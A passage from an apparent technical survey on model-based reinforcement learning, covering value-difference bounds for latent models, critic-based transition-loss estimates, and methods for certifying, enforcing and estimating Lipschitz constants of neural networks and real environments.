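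This doesn't affect the value-difference bound, but it does affect states near a cell boundary. If an encoder rounds the cart's position to the nearest metre, 8.499 m becomes 8 and 8.501 m becomes 9. Under the discrete metric, these two encodings are as far apart as any two latent states, so the inequality for pairs of real states allows their values to differ by the full possible range. The latent policy may also choose different actions on the two sides, so a cart near 8.5 m with a noisy sensor could switch between "advance" and "stop" at every reading. The policy also has to treat 8.51 m and 9.49 m identically, because both round to 9.

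Sensor noise matters only near a cell boundary. With cells 1 m wide and a sensor error of up to 1 mm, about 0.2% of positions are close enough to a boundary to be read as the wrong cell. If the cart is equally likely to be anywhere, this can increase the average transition loss by as much as 0.004, because misreadings can affect both the start and the end of a step. At γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies the loss by 99, so the limit on a probability grows by up to 0.4. A larger latent space has more boundaries. The 8,192 latent states in the Pendulum benchmark need 13 bits, and each bit the network computes can have its own boundary.

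### What a critic has to satisfy

When real and latent transitions are both random, the Kantorovich distance between them usually has no simple formula. By duality, the distance is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions. One can therefore train a critic network, as in Wasserstein GANs, to maximize this difference and train the latent model to minimize it.

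Delgrange and colleagues use two critics in their auto-encoded MDPs. One estimates the transition loss, and the other compares latent transitions from the original policy acting in the real environment with those from the simplified policy acting in the latent model, which pulls the simplified policy towards the original one. The critics update several times per model update. A gradient penalty, an extra loss term for slopes that differ from 1, keeps them roughly 1-Lipschitz. The transition critic also receives the real state and action, but the penalty applies only to how its output changes with the next latent state. This is enough because the transition loss measures a separate distance for each state and action.

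Any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower limit on the distance, and only the best one gives the distance itself. A critic that is undertrained or too small to represent the best function therefore underestimates the transition loss. For the parked cart, the best critic is f(x) = x, which gives the correct loss of 1 cm. A half-trained critic might be f(x) = 0.3x, which gives 3 mm. This lowers the calculated bound from 99 to 29.7, but the gap in value is still 99, so the transferred guarantee is false. An untrained critic that outputs a constant would give a loss of 0, even though the model is wrong.

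A critic that violates its Lipschitz constraint usually overestimates the distance. If its slope reaches k, its estimate can be up to k times the true distance. For example, a critic with a step of height 1 between the real and predicted positions would estimate a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0.01. The resulting guarantee would be valid but far too weak. The violation also distorts training, because the latent model is corrected most strongly for errors in regions where the critic is steep.

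A gradient penalty even encourages a small violation. Take a critic with the same slope k everywhere and let W be the true distance. Training maximizes βkW − δ(k − 1)², where β and δ are the weights of the estimate and the penalty. The best slope is

$$k = 1+\frac{\beta W}{2\delta}$$

With W = 0.4 and a penalty weight ten times β, the slope is 1.02 and the estimate is 2% too high. The estimate still isn't safe to rely on, because a critic can be too steep in some regions and badly trained in others, and then its output doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low.

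Other estimates don't need a critic. *Deep SPI* uses the average distance between independent draws, which can be too low only because of sampling error. If the latent model predicts a single point, the average distance from that point to the encoded next state is exact, even if the real environment is random. Gelada and colleagues assume determinism, so they train no critic.

| Estimate of the transition loss | Typical error | Effect on the guarantee |
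|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz critic, not fully trained or too small | Too low | Unsafe: the bound may be false |
| Critic steeper than 1, otherwise well trained | Too high | Safe but weaker |
| Critic too steep in places and badly trained in others | Either | Unsafe, because the direction is unknown |
| Average distance between independent draws | Too high | Safe but weaker |
| Distance to a single predicted point | None | Sound |
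| Any of these from too few transitions | Either | Unsafe without a confidence margin |

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange and colleagues use critics only to guide training. They estimate the certified losses separately, with a confidence margin, so a critic's errors can produce a worse model but not a false certificate.

*Deep SPI* gives a formula for the number of transitions needed to estimate its safe-improvement guarantee in a discrete latent space. By this formula, estimating the guarantee to within 1 unit of return at 95% confidence takes about 60 trillion transitions when γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −½ and ½, episodes average at most 200 steps, and the new policy is very close to the old one.

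### Collapsed encoders

The transition loss alone has a trivial solution. If the encoder sends every state to the same point, the next latent state is perfectly predictable. The reward loss counteracts this, because the model can't predict different rewards from a single point.

Gelada and colleagues observed this conflict in DonutWorld, their simulated ring. The agent sees a 32 × 32 image, but two coordinates are enough to describe its position, so the researchers used a two-dimensional latent space. A gradient penalty with a small weight pushed the slopes of the latent reward and transition networks towards 0, whereas the penalty for a critic pushes its slopes towards 1. Early in training, the latent states shrank almost to a point and the reward loss was high. Within a few thousand steps, the encoder had recovered the agent's position. Distances between latent states matched distances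 on the ring better than those from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. In a version with four identical rings, the encoder gave nearly the same latent state to matching positions on different rings, and these positions have equal values.

On Atari games the conflict was harder to resolve. When Gelada and colleagues trained the encoder only on the two losses, the latent states collapsed to zero. Using larger batches to give the reward loss more influence did not fix this. The agent matched a baseline with a random, untrained encoder only after they added an image reconstruction loss.

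*Deep SPI* tests a subtler failure in a small maze. A random event sends the agent into an upper corridor with probability 0.8 or a lower one with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1. Moving up brings a large reward in the upper corridor and a much larger penalty in the lower one. For a policy that always moves right, the two end cells have equal values, so training does little to make an encoder distinguish them. PPO merged the two cells, and its return stayed at about 4.8. The *Deep SPI* algorithm separated them, moved up only in the upper corridor and reached a return of about 8. Both agents had a discrete latent space with 256 states, so the result supports using the model losses but doesn't test Lipschitz constraints on networks.

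### Performance on benchmarks

For their main Atari experiment, Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to C51, an agent that learns the distribution of its future rewards. They trained on 60 games with three random seeds each. Judged by best average score, the combined agent did better than C51 on 44 games, worse on 14, and tied on two. Predicting the next latent state also worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next image. The experiments show that the losses help an agent learn, but Gelada and colleagues did not calculate a value-difference bound for any of the games.

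Delgrange and colleagues compared their auto-encoded MDPs with VAE-MDPs, their 2021 method, which trains on a substitute for the transition loss. On the five control benchmarks, with five seeds each, the new method distilled policies up to 10 times faster. The simplified policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better. The certified losses were close to the older method's or better.

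Part of the improvement came from a new latent transition model, which predicts each bit of the next latent state from the bits before it. The earlier method predicted each bit independently. Delgrange and colleagues give an example with three bits, the first two of which mark "goal" and "unsafe". From the starting state, the next state is a goal half the time and one of two unsafe states otherwise. Independent bits give a 25% chance of a state that is both goal and unsafe, which never occurs. The total variation distance from the true distribution is 9/16, and training cannot remove this error while the bits stay independent.

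In its Atari experiments, *Deep SPI* made the latent reward and transition models Lipschitz but left the encoder unconstrained. Both models were GroupSort networks, whose structure guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Delgrange and colleagues found these networks faster than a gradient penalty, which needs extra samples from the latent transition model.

Their algorithm had the best overall scores, and in a wider set of 61 games it improved on PPO in 41. A run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO and 60 for PPO with the added losses. Its transition loss averaged 0.14 lower than that of PPO with the added losses (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. Both agents used the same architecture, which makes the comparison fairer than one between models with different constraints. But the encoders could still learn different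 scales, so some of the difference in transition loss may reflect smaller latent distances rather than better predictions.

Delgrange and colleagues also trained policies entirely on trajectories generated by the latent model. These agents learned useful behaviour in several games, but their median score was below those of the agents trained on real trajectories.

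## Bounding and enforcing the Lipschitz constant of a network

The formula K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P) needs the Lipschitz constants of the latent rewards (K_R) and transitions (K_P). If the value used for K_P is too low, the guarantee may be false. If it is a valid upper bound but so loose that γK_P exceeds 1, the formula gives no guarantee.

Only a certified upper bound, a number proven to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant, is safe to use in a guarantee-transfer bound. People often confuse it with a sampled lower bound, which is the steepest slope found at the inputs tested. For example, the network 1000·ReLU(x − 5) − 1000·ReLU(x − 5.001) takes a position x, in metres, on a 10 m track. Its output is 0 up to 5 m, rises to 1 over the next millimetre and then stays at 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. If the slope is measured at 1,000 random positions, there is about a 90%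 chance that they all miss the rise and the estimate is 0.

CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, estimates a network's Lipschitz constant by fitting an extreme-value distribution to sampled slopes and extrapolating to the largest slope. The estimate can be above or below the true constant and, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, it comes without a formal certificate.

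A training penalty adds a term for steep slopes to the training loss. This may well make the network smoother, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. In the example, a penalty on the slopes at the same 1,000 positions would usually be zero, so training would leave the climb unchanged.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A ReLU network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights, adding constants called biases, and applying ReLU. Adding a bias doesn't change distances, and ReLU never increases them. A matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. The constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so for a network with L weight matrices

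$$K(f) \le \|W_L\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$$

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose repeatedly until it points in the direction W stretches most. Stopping early gives a value that is slightly too low, since no direction is stretched by more than ‖W‖, so a strict certificate needs a margin. Asadi and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never too low but can be far too high. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, this bound is 10, while the true constant is 1.

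The product can exceed the true constant even when every norm is exact. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$$

The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), so its norm is √2. The second layer adds the two entries after a ReLU, and its norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the network computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

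The product bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation function, and for some of them the network's Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. For example, if we keep the weights and replace ReLU with the absolute value, the network computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|. A tighter bound for the ReLU network therefore has to use a property of ReLU that the absolute value lacks.

The product also depends on which weights are used to represent the function. Because ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x), the network 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) computes the same function as before, but its product is 10.1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any ReLU network can be rewritten to make the product arbitrarily large without changing the function.

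The product overestimates the Lipschitz constant more as networks get deeper. Virmaux and Scaman calculated in 2018 that if the dominant directions of successive wide layers were unrelated, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, which compounds to about 94,000 for 11 layers. This is only a rough guide, because the layers of a trained network are related. Kuang and colleagues cite published measurements in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

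### What the slope of ReLU adds

Between any two inputs, ReLU's average slope is at least 0 and at most 1, but the product of the layers' norms depends only on that slope lying between −1 and 1. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, the output has slope s₁ − s₂ if the two hidden units have slopes s₁ and s₂. This can't exceed 1 when both slopes lie between 0 and 1, but it would reach 2 if s₁ were 1 and s₂ were −1.

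Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a general method, LipSDP. It's easiest to see on the same small network. Take two inputs that differ by Δ, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the two hidden units. The slope restriction puts p between 0 and Δ, so p(Δ − p) ≥ 0. It puts q between 0 and −Δ, so q(−Δ − q) ≥ 0. The output changes by p + q, and multiplying out confirms that

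$$\Delta^2-(p+q)^2 = 2\,p(\Delta-p)+2\,q(-\Delta-q)+(\Delta-p+q)^2$$

No term on the right can be negative, so |p + q| is at most |Δ| and the constant is at most 1, and this time the bound is exact.

The difficulty is finding the right multipliers for a large network, which were both 2 here. LipSDP does it with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix has to define a quadratic expression that never changes sign. For one hidden layer with weights W₀ before it and W₁ after it, the problem is

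$$\text{minimize } \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T\\ T W_0 & -2T+W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0$$

where T is diagonal with one non-negative entry per hidden neuron, and "⪯ 0" means that the quadratic expression is never positive. The certified constant is √ρ. For a network with fixed weights, the constraint is linear in ρ and T, so a solver can find the best ρ without getting stuck in a local optimum. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect the result, because its entry in T can absorb the factor.

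The original paper also allowed entries of T that link pairs of neurons, which was supposed to give tighter bounds. Other researchers later found counterexamples showing that these bounds can be invalid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) therefore uses only the diagonal version, and certificates computed with this method should too. Fazlyab and colleagues remarked that the version with all the links almost matched a lower bound, but this is not evidence of how tight the diagonal version is.

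*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that LipSDP generally gives only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, even with one hidden layer. One cause is that the biases don't appear in the matrix. For example, suppose a network sums ten ramps, each the difference of two ReLU units and each rising from 0 to 1 over a separate unit interval. The steepest slope is 1. Changing only the biases could put all ten ramps on the same interval, where the slope would be 10, so a bound that doesn't depend on the biases must be at least 10.

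Another cause is that LipSDP's bound covers every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), whose output is always 0. Replacing ReLU with the identity would make the output −1,000,000x.

| Network | True constant | Product of norms | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 10.1 | 1 |
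| Ten ramps in ten places | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

### Larger networks

For a deep network, the LipSDP matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. A single eigenvalue decomposition of this matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, and a solver needs many such steps.

Most entries of the matrix in LipSDP's constraint are zero, because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) solves a sequence of small problems, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's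 bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, and that another method, EP-LipSDP, reaches the same optimum as LipSDP by solving an eigenvalue problem.

A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the solver with a formula for each layer. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, found a family of such formulas. For networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, their best formula gave bounds between 17.3 and 19.0, 3% to 8% below those from ECLipsE-Fast. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, a different formula was best and lowered the bound from 74.6 to 67.6. Every formula gives a valid upper bound, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

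Rescaling a network's neurons can give much of the improvement over the product in less time. On a three-layer digit network with 100 neurons per layer, Kuang and colleagues got a bound of 26.78 from the plain product and 17.88 from ECLipsE, which took almost five minutes. They then searched for the rescaling that makes the product smallest without changing the network's function. This took 31 seconds and gave 21.94, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

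These experiments compare upper bounds with one another, so they don't show how far the best bound is from the true constant. They also use classifiers, for which a constant of 18 may be acceptable. For latent transitions at γ = 0.99, the constant has to be below 1.0101.

### Exact constants and bounds for one region

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a network exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. For a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the on/off patterns of its neurons. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is linear and its slope is simple to compute. But 20 neurons already have about a million on/off patterns, only some of which an input can produce.

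LipMIP, a 2020 method by Jordan and Dimakis, represents each neuron's state as a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs. Luo and colleagues describe LipMIP as computing constants for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, whereas a transition loss often uses Euclidean distance. Converting an ℓ∞ constant to a Euclidean one can loosen the bound by a factor of √n in n dimensions, or 16 for a latent space with 256 dimensions. Branch-and-bound methods split the input region into parts, compute an upper bound for each part, and discard every part whose upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. All these exact methods can take exponential time.

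An option that takes less computation is a certified bound that holds only in a limited region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) works out layer by layer how far each neuron's input can vary while the network's input stays inside a given ball. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input is positive throughout the ball and 0 if its input is always negative. Putting these narrower slope ranges into the semidefinite constraints tightens the bound, and the computation still grows only linearly with depth. In experiments, the bound for a very small ball approached the network's slope at the ball's centre. For the staircase, using a ball that contains a single ramp can reduce the bound from 10 to 1.

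A value-difference bound can use a Lipschitz constant that holds only within a ball if the ball contains every latent state that the model can reach. Otherwise, one can cover a convex latent space with small balls and use the largest of their constants, because a straight line between any two states can be split into segments that each lie in one ball. With ten balls along each axis, though, a six-dimensional latent space needs a million balls.

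Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow in magnitude, and Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. A latent model with standard attention layers can therefore have a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded set of latent states, and the known bounds on that constant grow with the sequence length and the size of that set.

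### Enforcing a constant during training

The simplest way to limit a network's Lipschitz constant is weight clipping, which Arjovsky and colleagues used in 2017 to train the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. After each update, clipping sets every weight outside a fixed range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of that range. This limits the constant everywhere, but crudely. A 256 × 256 layer clipped at 0.01 can have a spectral norm of up to 2.56, for example when every weight is 0.01. If the weights are at the limit but their signs are random, the norm is about 0.32, and three such layers together shrink distances by a factor of 30 or more. A network like this has trouble representing even a function with slope 1. Gulrajani and colleagues criticized clipping for reducing the critic's capacity and for making gradients vanish or explode.

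They proposed the gradient penalty instead. For a critic it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\|\nabla f(x)\|-1\big)^2\Big]$$

with the average taken over sampled points. It leaves the weights free, so it restricts the network less, and a larger weight on the penalty buys smoothness at the expense of fit. But it only discourages steep slopes at the sampled points and doesn't forbid them even there. A network trained this way has no certified constant until somebody computes one afterwards, for instance with ECLipsE.

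Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Every layer is then 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz for all inputs. Multiplying the output by k gives a Lipschitz constant of at most k. Small errors in the norms can still matter for latent transitions. If power iteration underestimates each norm by 0.5%, a three-layer network can have a constant of 1.015, which is above the limit of 1.0101.

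The loss of accuracy comes from combining norm-one layers with ReLU. In a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, each hidden unit changes the slope of the output at one point, by at most the product of its input and output weights. If both layers have norm 1, the absolute values of these products sum to at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The cart's parking reward, −|x − 9|, changes slope from 1 to −1 at 9 m, a total change of 2, so no such network can represent it, even though it is 1-Lipschitz.

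GroupSort, an activation function that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes this obstacle. It divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it shrinks nothing, whereas ReLU discards every negative value. With groups of two, the absolute value takes three steps:

1. Turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). This layer has norm 1.
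2. Sort the pair, which gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2).
3. Subtract the first entry from the second and divide by √2. This layer also has norm 1, and the result is |x|.

The weight matrices should be as close to orthogonal as possible, so that they neither stretch nor shrink distances. Björck orthogonalization moves a matrix towards the nearest orthogonal one by repeated multiplication, and the Cayley transform converts any antisymmetric matrix into an exactly orthogonal one. The Lipschitz constant holds everywhere, up to the error left in the orthogonalization. The main drawback is computing time. Kuang and colleagues left GroupSort networks out of their classification experiment because they ran too slowly, although in *Deep SPI* they were faster than a gradient penalty.

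Direct parameterizations express the weights as a function of free parameters in such a way that every setting of the parameters satisfies the limit. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without ever checking it. Sandwich layers (Wang and Manchester, 2023) do this for the set of weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition. A convex potential layer (Meunier and colleagues, 2022) computes

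$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$$

which is 1-Lipschitz for any W and b. With W = 1 and b = −9 it equals x for positions up to 9 m and 18 − x beyond, so subtracting 9 gives the parking reward exactly.

LipSDP's condition can also constrain ordinary training, but the problem is then no longer convex because the weights are unknowns too. Ul Abdeen and colleagues alternate between gradient steps on the weights and a semidefinite program whose computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Splitting the program into an independent problem for each layer would take much less computation, but they prove that each layer's solution is then its squared spectral norm, so the bound is again the product of the layers' spectral norms.

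Kuang and colleagues compared several of these approaches on digit recognition, limiting the Lipschitz constant to values from 10 to 100. Test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and limits. For every method, though, the training loss was at least 100 times higher at a limit of 10 than at 100.

Their second experiment used a limit of 1, close to what latent transitions need. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the digit images, measuring distances in a norm that each network could learn. None of the established methods did appreciably better than principal component analysis, which is purely linear. The only clear improvement, 12% to 24% lower error, came from their own design, in which every neuron outputs a cosine and a sine. The training penalizes the product of the norms, raises the penalty whenever the product is over the limit, and keeps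 only versions of the network whose product is within it. Combining a penalty with this check certifies the limit everywhere. The experiment suggests that a limit near 1 can reduce accuracy considerably, although reconstructing digits is a different task from predicting motion.

### Learned dynamics with a limited constant

Asadi and colleagues tested whether limiting the Lipschitz constant of a transition model leads to better policies. They used two standard simulated tasks, Cart Pole (keeping a pole upright on a moving cart) and Pendulum. They trained the models on 15,000 recorded transitions for Cart Pole and 10,000 for Pendulum, keeping the weights below a limit k. For each value of k they tried, they trained 20 models and selected the one with the median cross-validation error. They then trained a policy entirely inside that model, using the true reward function, and measured the policy's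 return in the task itself.

In both tasks an intermediate k gave the best policy. A smaller experiment with random outcomes had a similar result. Five networks had to learn five functions from a mixture of the functions' data points, without labels showing which function each point came from. As k increased, the final error fell and then rose.

The rise in error at small k is unavoidable. One of the five functions was x² on the interval from −2 to 2, where its slope reaches 4, so a network with a smaller constant can't fit it. The reason for the worse performance at large k is less obvious. Asadi and colleagues regard it as consistent with their theory, in which errors compound more slowly when the constant is smaller. But their bound on the error after n steps depends on the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's constant. Once the model's constant is the larger of the two,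 raising it further doesn't change the bound unless the one-step error also grows. Overfitting is a likely explanation, since it would increase the one-step error on states outside the data.

The experiments don't provide guarantees. The limit k applies to the weights, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network can be larger than k. Asadi and colleagues also did not compute a value-difference bound for the selected models.

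### The model's constant and the real environment

Bounding the model's Lipschitz constant does not by itself guarantee anything about the real environment. A model that predicts "5 m" whatever the cart does has a constant of 0, the smallest possible, but the real cart can still drive off the cliff.

The guarantee also needs a bound on the model's error, and a strict limit on the Lipschitz constant can make that error large. Suppose two states are a distance d apart and the real dynamics move them K_T d apart, while the model's predictions for them are at most K_F d apart. By the triangle inequality, the errors in the two predictions add up to at least (K_T − K_F)d, so one of them is at least half of that. In the upright pendulum, where small deviations grow by a factor of about 1.5 per control interval, a model with a constant of 1 must mispredict the next state by at least 0.025 for one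 of two suitable states 0.1 apart. With γ = 0.99 and a reward slope of 1, the value-difference bound is then at least about 250, and training the model for longer or on more data can't bring it below that level.

If the model is K_F-Lipschitz and its one-step error is at most Δ everywhere, two real states a distance d apart lead to next states at most K_F d + 2Δ apart. The 2Δ term doesn't shrink with d, so the real dynamics may still jump by up to 2Δ between neighbouring states. For the cart, an error bound of 1 cm allows a jump of 2 cm at any position, including right at the edge.

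## Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a real environment

A worst-case transition loss covers every state, including unsampled ones. To extend the errors measured at sampled states to the rest, an engineer has to know how fast the model's error can change between states. A network's weights are enough to certify a bound on its Lipschitz constant, but a real environment's constant can only be estimated by trying inputs and comparing the outputs.

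### What can hide between two samples

The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two sampled inputs. Without noise, this is only a lower bound on the true constant, as it is for a network, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

Suppose an engineer places the cart at every whole centimetre of a 10 m track, 1,001 positions in all, and records where the same move takes it from each. The slope between any two measurements is 1. Now suppose a ridge in the floor between 5.00 m and 5.01 m throws the cart further forward, by an extra distance that climbs steadily from 0 at 5.00 m to 50 cm at 5.005 m, then falls back to 0 at 5.01 m. The measurements would be the same, but the Lipschitz constant would be 101. If the ridge were half as wide and added the same maximum distance, the constant would be 201, so the data are compatible with any constant from 1 upwards.

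*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input. Data do provide a lower confidence bound, which converges to the true constant as they accumulate. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

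Many verification methods therefore take the constant as given. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls Lipschitz continuity the central assumption behind guarantees that extend from samples to all states without any violation. Assuming that a finite constant exists is weak, since the cart with the ridge has one too, but the bound requires the constant's value.

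### Assumptions that exclude the ridge

A bound on curvature can exclude the ridge. If the slope changes by at most H per metre, then between two samples a distance h apart it can exceed the measured slope by at most Hh/2. With H = 2 and samples 1 cm apart, the cart's constant is at most 1.01. The function also stays within Hh²/8 of the straight line between the samples, which is 25 micrometres here. A 50 cm ridge would require H to be at least 40,000.

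With several inputs, the directions of the neighbouring samples matter too. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for the error e of a fitted model at a sampled point z:

$$\|\nabla e(z)\| \le \kappa\Big(B+\frac{H}{2}\,d\Big)$$

Here B is the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, d is the largest distance between neighbours, and κ measures how well the neighbours cover all directions. On a line, κ is 1. If a point's only neighbours lie along the axes of an n-dimensional space, κ is √n, because the function could be steepest along a diagonal. Between samples, the gradient can be larger by up to H times the distance to the nearest sample.

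Assuming that the dynamics belong to a known class of functions can also give a Lipschitz constant. If the dynamics are linear in one variable, two measurements determine the slope. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, which is standard for Gaussian processes, a method that predicts a function together with its uncertainty. It assumes that the unknown dynamics belong to a space of functions generated by a kernel, which specifies how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. With common kernels such as the squared exponential, this makes the dynamics Lipschitz. For a squared exponential kernel of height 1 and length scale ℓ, a function of norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. An engineer who chooses B = 10 and ℓ = 1 m therefore excludes the ridge by assumption.

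A noise model can help if only the average outcome matters. Suppose a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 10 cm shifts the cart just before each move. The ridge changes the slope of the average next position by at most 0.06, because the cart is rarely on the ridge. All three assumptions have to come from knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, since the 1,001 measurements are equally consistent with a ridge and a flat floor.

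### Extrapolating from the steepest slopes

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can be used to estimate an upper limit that no sample has reached. Wood and Zhang applied it to Lipschitz constants in 1996, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses their method on recorded transitions.

The function sin x between −1 and 1 illustrates why the largest slopes in random batches can be used to estimate a Lipschitz constant. It is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1. Draw two random inputs and compute the slope between them. For small t, the chance that this slope is within t of 1 is about 5.4t. The steepest of 100 such slopes therefore falls short of 1 by more than t with probability (1 − 5.4t)¹⁰⁰, or about e^(−540t), so the average shortfall is about 0.002. No batch reaches 1, but the shortfalls of many batches follow a roughly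 exponential distribution, and fitting that distribution to the batch maxima gives an estimate of the limit.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes this general. If the suitably rescaled maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution function is

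$$F(w)=\exp\left(-\Big(\frac{\gamma-w}{\alpha}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\quad\text{for } w<\gamma$$

and 1 above γ, which serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) For the sine, γ = 1, α = 1/540 and β = 1.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, add a test and a margin to the recipe:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of inputs and compute the slope for each pair.
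2. Keep the steepest slope in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, which gives an estimate of the endpoint and its standard error.
5. Compare the fitted distribution with the maxima by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and give up if the test rejects the fit at the 5% level.
6. Add a multiple of the standard error to the endpoint. For 97.5% confidence the multiple is 1.96.

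*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the CLEVER estimate, fits the same family to the gradients of a network.

Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the stated confidence is valid only as the number of pairs per batch goes to infinity, because the theorem describes only the limit. The batch size needed depends on the unknown function. Suppose the sine has a spike 0.001 high and 0.00002 wide, with sides of slope about 100. In 100 batches of 100 pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 inputs lands on the spike. The maxima are then the same as those of the plain sine, so the test is just as likely to accept the fit, and the method returns about 1 with a small standard error, instead of about 100.

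Passing the test means only that it found no discrepancy between the fitted distribution and the collected maxima. Passing does not prove that the constant is finite. If one side of the spike were vertical, the constant would be infinite and the chance of missing the spike would still be 82%. The margin is also doubtful for the plain sine, since standard theory supports a normal approximation for the endpoint only if β is above 2.

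*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) assumes that the system is Lipschitz, and therefore that its Lipschitz constant is finite. It concludes that the slopes have an upper limit and chooses the reverse Weibull family for that reason. Recent control papers still claim convergence only in the limit. *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) compares only inputs within a set distance of each other, and its estimate tends to the true value only as that distance goes to zero and the sample counts go to infinity. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) also has convergence in the limit, and it gives a confidence bound for estimates from finite data.

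### The constant of the model's error

Knuth and colleagues apply the recipe to the model's error, the difference between the real dynamics f and the learned dynamics g, which can have a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the dynamics. The cart's model is off by the same 1 cm everywhere, so its error has a constant of 0, although the dynamics have a constant of 1. An engineer who knew only that f and g were both 1-Lipschitz could conclude only that the error's constant is at most 2.

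Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f − g on a domain D. By the triangle inequality, the error at a new input is at most the error at the nearest training input plus L times the distance to it. Write e for the largest training error and b for the greatest distance from any point in D to the nearest training input. Then the error anywhere in D is at most

$$\varepsilon = L\,b+e$$

In a one-dimensional illustration, Knuth and colleagues fit a straight line to curved dynamics on the interval from −1 to 2. With L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, ε is 0.186. More than half of this is the training error e, so extra data would reduce ε only until the model's misfit dominated.

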